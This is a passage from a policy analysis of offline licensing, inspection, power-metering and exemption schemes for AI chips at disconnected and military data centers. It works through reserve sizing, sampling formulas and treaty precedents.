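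A month of computing on 10,000 chips can still be enough for the first stage of training a strong model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that uses 49 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of one) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation by multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, or 28 days on the example cluster. DeepSeek put the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the best models of the time. The estimate leaves out later stages of training and all failed experiments, so a site couldn't develop such a model from scratch in 28 days, but it might well finish one that was already under way.

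The frontier is much further off. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, and would occupy the same 10,000 chips for four years. An authority worried only about the very largest models could therefore allow a cluster of this size quite a long window. The same window at a bigger site would be a different matter:

| H100-class chips | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 5 × 10^26 operations |
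|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 145 days |
| 1,500,000 | 5 hours | 10 days |

The last row matches the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. If each chip there had one of Petrie's 6.8-day example licenses, the licenses would cover about 70% of the Grok 4 total. Couriers could not deliver licenses often enough to keep the window short at a disconnected site that large.

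These estimates are less firm than they look because they depend on chip utilization and arithmetic precision. A license measured in clock cycles limits only how long each chip runs, so an owner who raised utilization from 40% to 50% would get a quarter more computing from the same stock of licenses. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double an H100's peak speed.

Training totals are also the wrong measure if the authority wants to stop a site from using a model it already has. Any harm could start on the first day of the window, so the number of days would matter more than the number of operations. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so at 40% utilization the 10,000 chips could process about 3.5 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's model, though systems that generate text usually run well below that.

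### Sizing a reserve for restarts

If deliveries come every 90 days and each license covers seven days of continuous work, 13 licenses per chip are enough to last 91 days. But in Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license, so the site needs spares. With five spares, each chip has 18 licenses, which last 126 days if no chip restarts. An owner who had just received a refusal would presumably avoid restarting any chips, and in 126 days the cluster could perform 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

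Five spares per chip allow for uneven restarts. Chips restart once every 100 days on average, but some restart more often, and they can't share spares because each license works in only one chip. If restarts happen at random, about 630 of the 10,000 chips would restart more than twice before the next delivery, and with only two spares each they might run short. With three spares the number at risk falls to about 135, and with five to about three. A site-wide power failure uses up one license on every chip at once.

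Most of the spare licenses would go unused. The average chip would use 13.3 licenses in 90 days and have 4.7 left. If the authority sent another 18 per chip every 90 days, an honest site would have almost 19 surplus licenses per chip after a year, and the next delivery would extend the exposure window past eight months.

More frequent deliveries shorten the window. With a delivery every 30 days, five licenses cover the interval, and three spares give the same protection against restarts as five did over 90 days. These eight licenses last 56 days, less than half the window of the quarterly schedule.

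How long a site can keep running after a refusal also depends on when the refusal comes. Under the quarterly schedule, the site has up to 126 days of running time just after a delivery, but no more than 36 just before the next one. If concern about a site develops gradually, the authority can wait until the end of the cycle and withhold the next batch. In an emergency, it has to assume the site can run for the full 126 days.

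### One long license or many short ones

A single 90-day license per chip would be simpler to deliver and would use less of the chip's permanent memory, but a chip that restarted on the second day would lose the remaining 88 days of its license. The number of spares needed depends on how often chips restart, not on license length, so a reserve of longer licenses would allow much more total operating time. The table assumes deliveries every 90 days, five spares and one restart per chip every 100 days. Its last column shows how long 100 free fuse bits would last if each license burned one.

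| License length | Licenses per chip, with spares | Exposure window if no chip restarts | Life of 100 fuse bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95 | 95 days | 3 months |
| 7 days | 18 | 126 days | 22 months |
| 30 days | 8 | 240 days | 7 years |
| 90 days | 6 | 540 days | 16 years |

Daily licenses would bring the exposure window close to the shortest that quarterly deliveries allow, but they would use up an existing chip's memory almost immediately. Petrie proposes larger licenses to deal with scarce memory, but these would lengthen a disconnected site's window in two ways, since the spares would grow along with the regular licenses.

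Future chips could avoid this trade-off. Petrie's counter-based security blocks would have enough memory for daily licenses. A counter that kept its value through a power failure would be better still, because the site would need no spare licenses for restarts, only a margin for late deliveries. For existing chips, licenses lasting one to four weeks seem the most reasonable compromise, with shorter licenses for sites that can get monthly deliveries.

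### Counting use or counting days

Eighteen weekly licenses last 126 days only if the chips work all the time. If the meter counts clock cycles and an idle chip's clock stops, a cluster that is busy a quarter of the time could make the same stock last 504 days, doing the same total work. (If the clock keeps running while a chip waits for work, idle time uses up the allowance too.) A usage allowance therefore limits how much work an owner can do after a refusal, but not when. The owner could finish an urgent job immediately, or switch the chips off and start again a year later.

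If a license has an expiry date instead, the authority knows what day the chips will stop, and an idle site can't save unused time for later. But a normally quiet cluster could run at full capacity until that day. If its chips had been busy a quarter of the time, it could do four times as much work before the license expires as its past activity would suggest.

Expiry dates also help at a disconnected site because the chip can reread the same license file after a restart and check the date. A restart therefore doesn't use up a license, and the site needs no spares. With deliveries every 90 days and a 20-day margin for late ones, the exposure window would be 110 days. The difficulty is still finding a clock that the owner can't set back.

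The license in *Resourced Authority* combines the two limits. For the quarterly site, the authority might allow enough cycles for 91 days of work and set the expiry date 110 days ahead. The chips would still run out of cycles if the owner set the clock back, and any leftover cycles would expire if the chips sat idle. However, the site would again need restart spares unless the chips could save their cycle counts when the power went off.

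### Proof of use before new licenses

To address stockpiling, Petrie proposes making new licenses depend on signed reports from the chips that they have used the old ones. The authority can then top up the reserve to a fixed level instead of sending the same number of licenses every time. Suppose the fixed level is 18, the authority has issued licenses up to number 36, and a chip reports that it last used number 31. The chip has five left, so the authority sends 13. The exposure window stays at 126 days however long the arrangement lasts, and a chip that has been idle gets fewer new licenses.

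This requires the site to send a report at every renewal, even with numbered licenses. A site behind a data diode that only lets data in can't send one, and a classified site may not want to. Inspectors could read the license numbers during visits, and the authority might then accept less frequent reports.

Without reports, the authority could still avoid the worst of the buildup by sending 18 licenses per chip in the first delivery and 13 in each later one. At a site that runs constantly, the reserve would shrink by about one license per chip every nine months, and the authority could top it up occasionally. At a site whose chips were idle half the time, the reserve would still grow by six or seven licenses per chip each quarter.

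Broadcom, which owns VMware, already sells software on similar terms. Disconnected customers of VMware Cloud Foundation must upload a usage file by hand and download a new license file at least every 180 days, according to VMware. Broadcom's *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition* explains that each exchange extends the license by 180 days, but never past the end of the customer's contract. A license authority could similarly approve a site for several years while issuing it short-lived licenses. The precedent is weaker on enforcement, because programs that are already running continue even if the customer sends no usage data.

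### Signing ahead without handing everything over

In 2020 ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address directory, had to build up a reserve of digital signatures at short notice. Digital signatures let computers check that entries in the directory's top level, the root zone, are genuine. ICANN produces signatures for the root zone's keys about every three months at a "key ceremony", for which trusted people from several countries travel to one of two secure facilities.

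Each key signing ceremony normally covers one calendar quarter, divided into nine slots of about 10 days (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023). ICANN therefore produces a batch of short authorizations at once, much as a license authority would sign several weekly licenses per chip.

When the pandemic stopped travel, the ceremony planned for April was in doubt. Without it, signature checks would have started to fail in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) sets out four options: hold the ceremony as planned, hold it with only US-based participants, hold it with a minimal group from the Los Angeles area, or suspend signing.

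ICANN chose the Los Angeles option. Its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes a plan to have seven people in the secure facility, have the others take part remotely, and produce nine months of signed material instead of three. The ceremony took place on April 23. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists signing logs for the three quarters. Their time stamps span about 12 minutes, so the extra six months took almost no additional work once the right people were in the room.

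ICANN planned to release the nine months of material on the normal schedule to the organization that maintains the root zone, keeping the extra material in secure storage until it was due. A license authority could likewise sign a year of licenses while it was able to and send them out one quarter at a time. The site's exposure window would be no longer than before, because the authority would hold the reserve.

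A missed signing could be a serious risk for chip licensing. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, but ICANN found that spreading trusted roles around the world, which normally reduces risk, made it hard to bring people together in a crisis. ICANN also had a damaging last resort, which was to ask network operators to turn off the signature checks, but owners of licensed chips would not have that option.

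### An emergency reserve inside the site

Licenses stored in the authority's safe can't be used if the courier can't reach the site. A government might therefore want to keep an emergency reserve on its own premises, which raises the question of who can open it.

The simplest version is a disc of licenses in a tamper-evident bag. Staff could open the bag at any time, and the authority would find out only at the next visit. The seal discourages casual use, but the authority still has to count every license in the bag as part of the exposure window.

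The authority would have more control if it encrypted the stored licenses. It could put a year of licenses on one disc (about 50 megabytes for 10,000 chips), encrypt each week's batch with a different key, and keep the keys. To release a batch, the authority would read out its 128-bit key, which is 32 characters, over the telephone. Staff would type the key in at the checking station, which would decrypt the batch, screen it and pass it on. A ship under radio silence could receive the key in a broadcast. None of the licensing proposals describes this arrangement, but it uses ordinary encryption and requires no change to chips that accept numbered licenses.

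Delivering licenses in encrypted form and releasing the keys later could even replace regular deliveries. With a new key each week and two unlocked spares per chip, the exposure window would be about three weeks, even if a courier came only once a year. The authority would occasionally have to release an extra batch to replace used spares, which would leave chips that hadn't restarted with one spare too many. The site should also request one key on the day the disc arrives, because it can't check that the encrypted files work without one.

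A military owner would probably still object, because the key might not arrive if the telephone lines were down or an enemy had attacked the authority. An outage and a refusal look the same from inside the site, so any reserve that keeps the chips running through an outage would also keep them running after the authority refused to send a key. Dividing each key among three organizations, any two of which could release it, would reduce the risk of an accidental shutdown but wouldn't resolve the conflict between the owner's need to operate during an outage and the authority's need to be able to stop the chips.

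The two sides would have to agree on how many days the reserve should last. A 14-day open reserve would let the 10,000-chip cluster perform another 4.8 × 10^24 operations after a refusal, about half the estimate for DeepSeek's model. That seems acceptable if it lets the cluster keep running through a two-week outage. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same reserve would allow 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

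### What happens when the time runs out

Companies that sell cloud software for use in customers' own buildings set widely varying limits on how long it can run without contact. License validation in one of Google's products can withstand 12 hours of disconnection, according to Google Cloud. Workloads on another, Distributed Cloud connected, keep running for up to seven days while disconnected. Azure Local must synchronize with Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days, and VMware's limit, as noted above, is 180 days.

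Restarts are also a problem for Google's seven-day product. By default, a machine that reboots while the site is disconnected can't refresh its authentication key, so it can't rejoin its cluster until the connection returns. Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* explains that customers can set an "offline reboot window" during which rebooted machines may rejoin. The window serves the same purpose as spare licenses, and the customer must set it before the connection fails.

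After 30 days without contact, Azure Local stops customers from creating new virtual machines but lets existing ones keep running, according to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*. But clusters that run Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, depend on certificates that are valid for 30 days, and Microsoft warns that these clusters may stop functioning if the connection isn't restored by then. For permanently disconnected sites, the company offers a separate version with its own license renewal.

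Letting current work continue indefinitely after a license expires would defeat the license's purpose, since the authority may want to stop a training run already in progress. A milder alternative to immediate shutdown, such as slowing the chips, would fit better. At the 1% speed of the RAND scheme that Ansari describes, the 10,000-chip cluster would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 operations, but it could still save its data and run a few small services.

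*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions even without a current license. If these included the work that a site must keep running, the owner would have less reason to demand a large emergency reserve. Petrie's firmware couldn't make this exception because it only counts clock cycles.

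## Inspections as a condition of renewal or a substitute for it

A license authority that gets no reports from a site can't tell whether the chips are still there, whether they run the licensing firmware, or how many unused licenses the site has saved up. An inspector can check all of this on site, and only the result has to leave the building. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, a higher rating than any kind of licensing receives, but warns that it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

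*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven provide for on-site inspectors, including all three that provide for offline licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect licensing to reduce inspectors' work. It would save less work at an air-gapped site, because someone has to bring the licenses there anyway and could inspect the chips on the same visit.

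An authority could hand over the next licenses only after a successful inspection, or it could drop licenses at disconnected sites and rely on inspections alone.

### A visit before each renewal

Suppose inspectors visit the 10,000-chip cluster every 90 days, shortly before the next licenses are due. They bring a list of the device IDs the authority has licensed and check some or all of the following.

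| Check | Method | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Compare the installed chips with the list | Missing or undeclared chips |
| Identity | Give a chip a fresh number and verify its signed answer | Substituted chips |
| Seals | Compare each seal with a photograph from the last visit | Opened servers |
| Tampering | Examine the chip and its packaging | Altered hardware |
| Firmware | Read the version and the rollback counter | Chips that run without a license |
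| License records | Compare the last license each chip used with the stock on the relay | Hoarded licenses |

The identity check needs a nonce, but the whole exchange takes place in one room, so nothing has to leave the site. The licenses could already be on site in encrypted form, and the authority would release the key by telephone once the inspectors reported success.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of options for what inspectors report, from a bare yes or no, to a fixed amount of extra information, to whatever they want to pass on. A bare "no" reveals almost nothing about the site, but the authority can't tell from it whether somebody has stolen a hundred chips or mistyped a serial number. If 0.1% of an honest site's records contain a mistake, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 26% chance of finding one. With quarterly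 checks, a rule that any discrepancy blocks renewal would therefore block an honest site's renewal about once a year. The site should have a chance to correct its records and repeat the check before the inspectors report a failure.

Inspectors could also invalidate a site's hoarded licenses. If they watched each chip restart and accept a new license numbered above all the old ones, the chips would then reject every license the site had saved. This requires the owner's cooperation, so it could reduce the stockpile during a routine visit but would not work for stopping a site that has just been refused a license.

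For random-nonce chips, the inspectors could bring the signing module with them, so it would not spend years in the owner's building as a signing relay would. But a chip that restarted after they left would be idle until the next visit. If each chip restarts once every 100 days on average, about a quarter would have stopped by the end of each month, even with monthly visits and month-long licenses. The site might also refuse to let the module leave after it had been connected to a classified network. The authority would then have to bring a new one each time and watch staff destroy the old one.

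### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip to detect large-scale diversion. If they choose chips at random from the list and ask staff to produce them, the chance that at least one turns out to be missing is

1 − (1 − d)^n

where d is the share of chips that somebody has diverted and n is the number of chips checked. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − d, so the chance that all n are present is that figure multiplied by itself n times. With 1% of the chips missing, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If 10% are missing, 29 checks are enough for the same confidence. If only 0.1% are missing, it takes almost 3,000.

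Sampling has been part of AI verification proposals from early on. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of an owner's chips for traces of forbidden training runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to records of network traffic and calculates that 3,200 checks would find 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence.

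The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. But a small share of a large cluster can still be many chips. In a 100,000-chip cluster, 1% is 1,000 chips, and detecting the loss of 100 chips would take about 3,000 checks.

At small sites the formula gives a higher number of checks than necessary, because it is for sampling in which the same chip can be picked twice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact formula for a sample without repeats. If five chips are missing from a 500-chip containerized data center, inspectors need 225 checks instead of 299 for 95% confidence. With so few chips, they could also check them all.

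The formula also assumes that each check is independent. AI chips usually sit in servers of eight, and a thief would probably take whole servers, so opening 38 servers and counting the 304 chips inside does not provide 304 independent checks. If 1% of the servers are missing, checking 38 has only a 32% chance of revealing it. Choosing 300 chips individually avoids this problem but involves about 270 different servers. If staff had to switch off each server to show a chip, more than 2,100 chips would lose the rest of their current licenses. Inspectors should therefore check identities by signature while the chips are running, and open only a few servers.

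Neither side should choose the sample of chips alone. A site that could predict the choice would make sure those chips were present, and a hostile inspector could keep picking the most sensitive racks. The two sides could each write down a secret random number and exchange hashes of the numbers. They would then reveal the numbers and use the sum to pick chips from the list.

### What a sample misses

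A site that has diverted chips could borrow replacements for the visit. Any chip of the right model will do if inspectors only count, but if they check identities, the site has to bring back the missing chips or copy their secret keys. A hundred chips fill about 13 servers, which fit in one truck, so an owner with several sites could move the same chips from one to another ahead of the inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. During the visit, inspectors would watch the exits of rooms they had not yet checked, in case staff were moving chips around the building. Visiting all of an owner's sites at once would make it even harder to present the same chips at more than one site.

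Tampering can be invisible from the outside. If 1% of chips are altered and a test detects only half of those, inspectors need about 600 checks rather than the 300 needed with a perfect test. If the test never detects the alteration, no sample is large enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of hardware tests which concludes that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might change the doping of a few transistors or replace one piece of silicon inside the package. Stronger audits would include destroying some chips to examine them. Ansari cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines destructive tests with short-notice visits and continuous monitoring, but the scale's creators consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

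Inspecting a sample also reveals little about what the chips did last month. Shavit proposes that the firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors could later compare these snapshots with the owner's training records to detect a forbidden run from the past few months. The owner could show them hashes instead of the weights. But the owner would have to keep a full transcript of every training run, and the two sides would have to verify together that it matched, which would be a demanding requirement for a weapons laboratory.

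### Announced, periodic and short-notice visits

An announced visit is the easiest for a secret site to manage, since staff can put away papers and arrange escorts, but it also gives them time to bring back missing chips. A fixed timetable has the same weakness, because a site that passes on January 1 and expects the next visit on April 1 knows it has 90 days between inspections.

Visits on random dates take away that certainty. However, the 10,000-chip cluster needs 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. With four random visits a year, the chance that none falls within a given 29-day period is 73%. With 12 visits, it is 39%.

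Random dates work only if notice is short. Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, once had to give 24 hours' notice of certain inspections. States that have accepted its Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement from the 1990s, allow it in with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours might be too little time to bring back a truckload of servers from another city, but also too little for a classified site to get ready, unless staff had already rehearsed a procedure.

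Inspections tied to renewal are hard to keep secret because the site knows when its licenses expire. They are also most useful just before new licenses are delivered, when the site has the least running time left. The authority could combine a scheduled inspection before each delivery with one or two short-notice inspections a year, and count a failure in either kind of inspection against the next renewal.

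### Visits instead of licenses

If inspections replaced licenses, the chips would run without a license check, which would remove most of the practical problems described in earlier sections. The site would need no courier, relay or reserve, and a power failure would cause no disruption beyond the outage itself. However, the authority would lose the automatic stop. An inspector could report a violation, but the chips would keep running until the owner switched them off or was forced to.

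Koopmanschap and Barten see complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. This is convincing if the authority controls the switch, but at a military site the host would control it, and the host might be the party the authority wanted to stop.

Unlocked chips would also be worth more to a thief than licensed ones. Baker and colleagues mention offline licensing as a way to disable undeclared servers, but it can't disable exempt chips. A site with unlocked chips would therefore need closer checks on what leaves the building.

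*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a stronger arrangement, with inspectors always present to catch violations such as hardware tampering. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. That staffing might be reasonable for a very large cluster but not for a 500-chip container at a remote station.

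Visits can also stop for reasons unrelated to the site. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during the invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA kept inspecting through the pandemic. An interruption like this eventually halts a lawful cluster if renewal depends on a visit, but leaves the cluster running unmonitored if visits have replaced licenses. The owner will prefer that the cluster keep running and the authority will prefer that it stop, so they should agree in advance on what happens when inspectors can't travel.

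### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that let a host hide secrets while inspectors check a specific fact. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state can request managed access to protect information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The limits must not prevent the agency from doing the work needed for credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

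The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes into more detail. Its Verification Annex sets rules for challenge inspections, which one member can request at a site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. It may ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

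Most of this would work in a data center. Staff could turn off screens, cover the cabling that shows how the cluster is arranged, and take inspectors only to the racks chosen in the random draw. The restriction on sample analysis is the most useful precedent. A handheld reader could check a chip's signature and show only whether the chip was on the list, as the chemical test shows only whether a listed substance is present. The site could keep the reader afterward so that no information left on it.

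The convention's timetable would suit chips less well. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and then up to 108 hours before it has to let the team inside the perimeter. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, because the main risk under the convention is that the host will remove evidence. A host with missing chips would want to bring chips in, so inspectors would have to watch arriving vehicles as well.

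By 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, and states had only practiced them in exercises. Nuclear arms control is more encouraging. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states accepted having inspectors physically close to sensitive information.

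### National and international inspectors

If the license authority is a national regulator, it can send citizens with security clearances as inspectors. These inspectors could enter a weapons laboratory under the same rules as its own staff, read the full license records and report a one-word result to uncleared colleagues. Managed access would still limit what they learned, but a mistake would do less damage because they would already have a legal duty to keep what they saw secret. This seems the most practical arrangement for enforcing a country's own licensing rules.

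Inspections by a government's own employees would do little to reassure other countries. If licensing is meant to show a rival that the government has stopped a training run, the rival won't accept those employees' word. Foreign inspectors would be more credible, but the host country would be much less willing to admit them. Baker and colleagues note that a host may trust a neutral third party more than a rival not to steal information or sabotage equipment, but that such a body could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. They suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

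Both treaty systems let a state reject individual inspectors in advance. This helps a host exclude suspected spies, and a license authority would probably have to offer something similar. The authority should keep a large enough pool of inspectors that a state couldn't delay a visit by rejecting one after another.

### Separating AI data centers from military sites

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that countries avoid putting AI data centers at sensitive military facilities. Inspections and chip tracking could be much harder there, because sensitive information might leak. They rate the measure's feasibility as high and estimate that it would take one to two years.

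Separating a cluster from a military base would help most when the base hosts it only for convenience or protection. Inspectors could enter through a separate gate without passing aircraft or weapons, and a separate power supply could be metered without revealing the load of the whole base. Separation would help little when the computing itself is secret, because a cluster that trains on intelligence data would still contain that data if it moved to a commercial business park.

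Scher and Thiergart also recommend separating AI chips from other computers, as does the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to the draft's commentary, though, separating them could be more inconvenient than inspecting a mixed data center. Separation would be impossible at El Capitan because each of its processors combines an AI chip with a CPU.

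### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras can record what happens between visits without sending data off-site. An inspector puts a seal across the lid of a server or the door of a rack, photographs its unique pattern, and checks it at the next visit. The IAEA checked 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a server but not why. Data center staff regularly replace broken parts, so the site would need a supply of numbered seals and a way to log each repair.

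Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors would check on site as the IAEA does. Scher and Thiergart would point the cameras at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies any. The recordings could stay in a sealed box at the site until the next visit. Data centers already have security cameras, so the main change would be that someone other than the operator controls some of them. A classified site might still object to a camera in the computer hall, where it could film screens, faces and work routines. A camera outside the hall's only door would record less but could still show someone taking a server out.

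Baker and colleagues borrow another IAEA practice for new buildings, in which inspectors compare the building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms. They also propose inspecting suspected undeclared clusters flagged by satellite images or public information. But they class all of these measures, cameras included, as supplements, because each is either very limited in scope or possible to evade. They put more weight on monitoring devices in or around the chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Interviews and whistleblower programs would be difficult at a classified site, where employees can go to prison for describing their work to an outsider.

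### Power meters

The chips' electricity use may give some indication of what they are computing, which a camera can't show. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on the power supply could reveal a large training run in a data center whose operator claims only to be running finished models. The authority would own and seal the meter, so it would not have to trust the operator or the chips.

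When many chips train a model together, they calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Answering users' requests produces a more irregular load. In a real run, the timing of the training cycle drifts as chips heat up or networks slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar that finds the most plausible slowly changing line through a series of noisy measurements.

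In tests on five-minute windows of simulated power data, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and it raised a false alarm in 1% of windows without training. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looked for a fixed rhythm, fell from 98% to 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection dropped to 33%.

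Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising a run, such as adding random pauses or mixing in other work. In 43 of 46 settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of runs. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid training well. Its strongest form escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the tracker caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

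The disguise didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computing. In a small test, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. At a licensed site this would also use up 93% more licenses, so the two measures would reinforce each other. Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic in 2024. They expected that an operator could disguise training with little loss of speed, perhaps a 20% slowdown, unless inspectors could temporarily see the code and record what approved work looked like on the meter.

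The numbers come from a model of a data center, and the learning penalty comes from a language model with only 30 million parameters. A large battery between the meter and the chips could completely smooth out the rhythm in power use, unless the authority put a second meter behind the battery. Other programs with a regular cycle also set off the alarm, which could be a serious problem at a weapons laboratory because many physics simulations similarly alternate between calculating and exchanging data. The meter also can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

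Kimpson and colleagues don't discuss military hosts, but such a host might refuse because two readings a second would show when a cluster was busy, when it failed, and whether work had surged before a military operation. The host would also have to accept a sealed device that it wasn't allowed to open, and couldn't easily confirm that the device took only two readings a second. Faster measurements can reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cable, working at 10 megahertz, distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The host could put its own filter in front of the meter, but the filter would have to leave the one-second rhythm intact, which is part of what the host might want to hide.

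A compromise would be to analyze the readings on site and release only a yes-or-no answer at each visit. Even a meter that recorded only hourly totals could show whether a site had complied with a refusal to renew. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100 chips draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, so 10,000 would draw roughly 16 megawatts. If the authority stopped renewing, most of that load should disappear by the end of the exposure window. If the site ran other equipment instead, it would have to explain what that equipment was.

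Parshall proposes measuring electricity use on the power lines that leave local substations, which wouldn't require a device on the host's property. He finds that even 16 chips on their own electricity meter would stand out in the United States, because they run day and night. Chips hidden behind a large factory's meter would not stand out, and finding them could take about 30,000 visits, roughly as many as US workplace safety inspectors make each year. He leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, as some military bases can.

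## Exemptions for military and classified sites

A defense ministry that doesn't want couriers, license servers or inspectors can ask the license authority to exempt its clusters. The licensing proposals don't specify what an exemption would involve, but if a government enacted one of these proposals, its armed forces would very likely ask for an exemption.

An exemption could take four forms: the law might not cover the site, the site might buy chips that have no license check, it might hold a license that never expires, or its own government might act as its license authority.

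### What each form leaves to verify

A purely legal exemption is the simplest to write, but a chip that requires a license would still not work without one. The exemption would suit chips already in use, because under Petrie's 2024 design they need licenses only after the owner installs new firmware, and an exempt site could skip the update. The authority could then learn about the site only from sales records, satellite images and electricity use. A chip that left the site would look like any other chip that had missed the update. The owner could also bring forbidden work into the site just by describing it as military.

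For new chips, the manufacturer could sell a version without the license check, either by burning a fuse at the factory to turn the check off or by supplying different firmware. The fuse is much safer because exempt firmware would carry the manufacturer's signature. If a single copy leaked, ordinary chips of the same model might accept it and never need a license again. Even with the fuse, smugglers would want exempt chips most, because an exempt chip would run until it wore out, while a chip stolen along with its stored licenses from the site with quarterly deliveries could run for about 126 days.

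A license that never expires would be difficult to provide in Petrie's design, because restarting a chip erases its remaining allowance. The 8-byte allowance in the example license file can hold about 340 years of work at 1.7 gigahertz, but it would last only until the first restart. The site would need a separate license for each restart, or firmware that let the chip reread a permanent one. Chips that use random nonces couldn't use a permanent license at all. The authority would at least know which chips had permanent licenses, and a thief would have to copy the license file as well as take the chip.

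If the government licenses its own sites, the chips keep their license check, and a defense ministry signs the licenses or runs a signing relay in each building. The site never depends on an outsider, and a stolen chip still stops when its licenses run out. But foreign governments learn only what the ministry tells them and can't stop the chips from running. The chips also have to accept the ministry's key, which the manufacturer should install only in chips sold to that government. Otherwise, a leaked key would unlock every chip of the same model.

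| Form of exemption | What an outside authority can still verify | How chips could leak out | How covert work could move in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law doesn't cover the site | Sales records and whatever is visible from outside | Chips leave unnoticed and need no license | The owner calls the work military |
| Chips without a license check | How many the manufacturer sold, and the identity of any chip inspectors can reach | A stolen chip runs anywhere, permanently | Nothing on the chip limits its use |
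| License that never expires | Which chips have one | A thief takes the chip and copies its license | Nothing on the chip limits its use |
| The government licenses itself | Only what the government reports | Stolen chips stop when their stored licenses run out | The government approves it |

### Keeping exempt chips in and other work out

A separate part number would let customs officers and resellers recognize an exempt chip. Because anyone can forge a printed number, the chip should also carry a certificate of its type, signed by the manufacturer. However, a separate part number would also show in sales records how many exempt chips a military had bought, and thieves would know which crates contained them.

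A registry of exempt chips would help investigators trace a leak. Other governments would want access to it, which the host would not want to give. The manufacturer could hold the registry instead and disclose only whether a chip that police have seized elsewhere is on it.

A cap on the number of exempt chips can slow the largest training runs, but it can't prevent every forbidden one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. By the draft's estimates, 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in 12 days and 100 could reach it in 117. For the run to take a year, a country could have only 32 exempt chips, but the El Capitan supercomputer alone has more than 44,000 processors. A cap of 10,000 chips would still slow a run at the frontier. At the speed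 the draft assumes, with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, 10,000 H100s would need about 19 months for a run as large as Grok 4's. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, they would need about four years.

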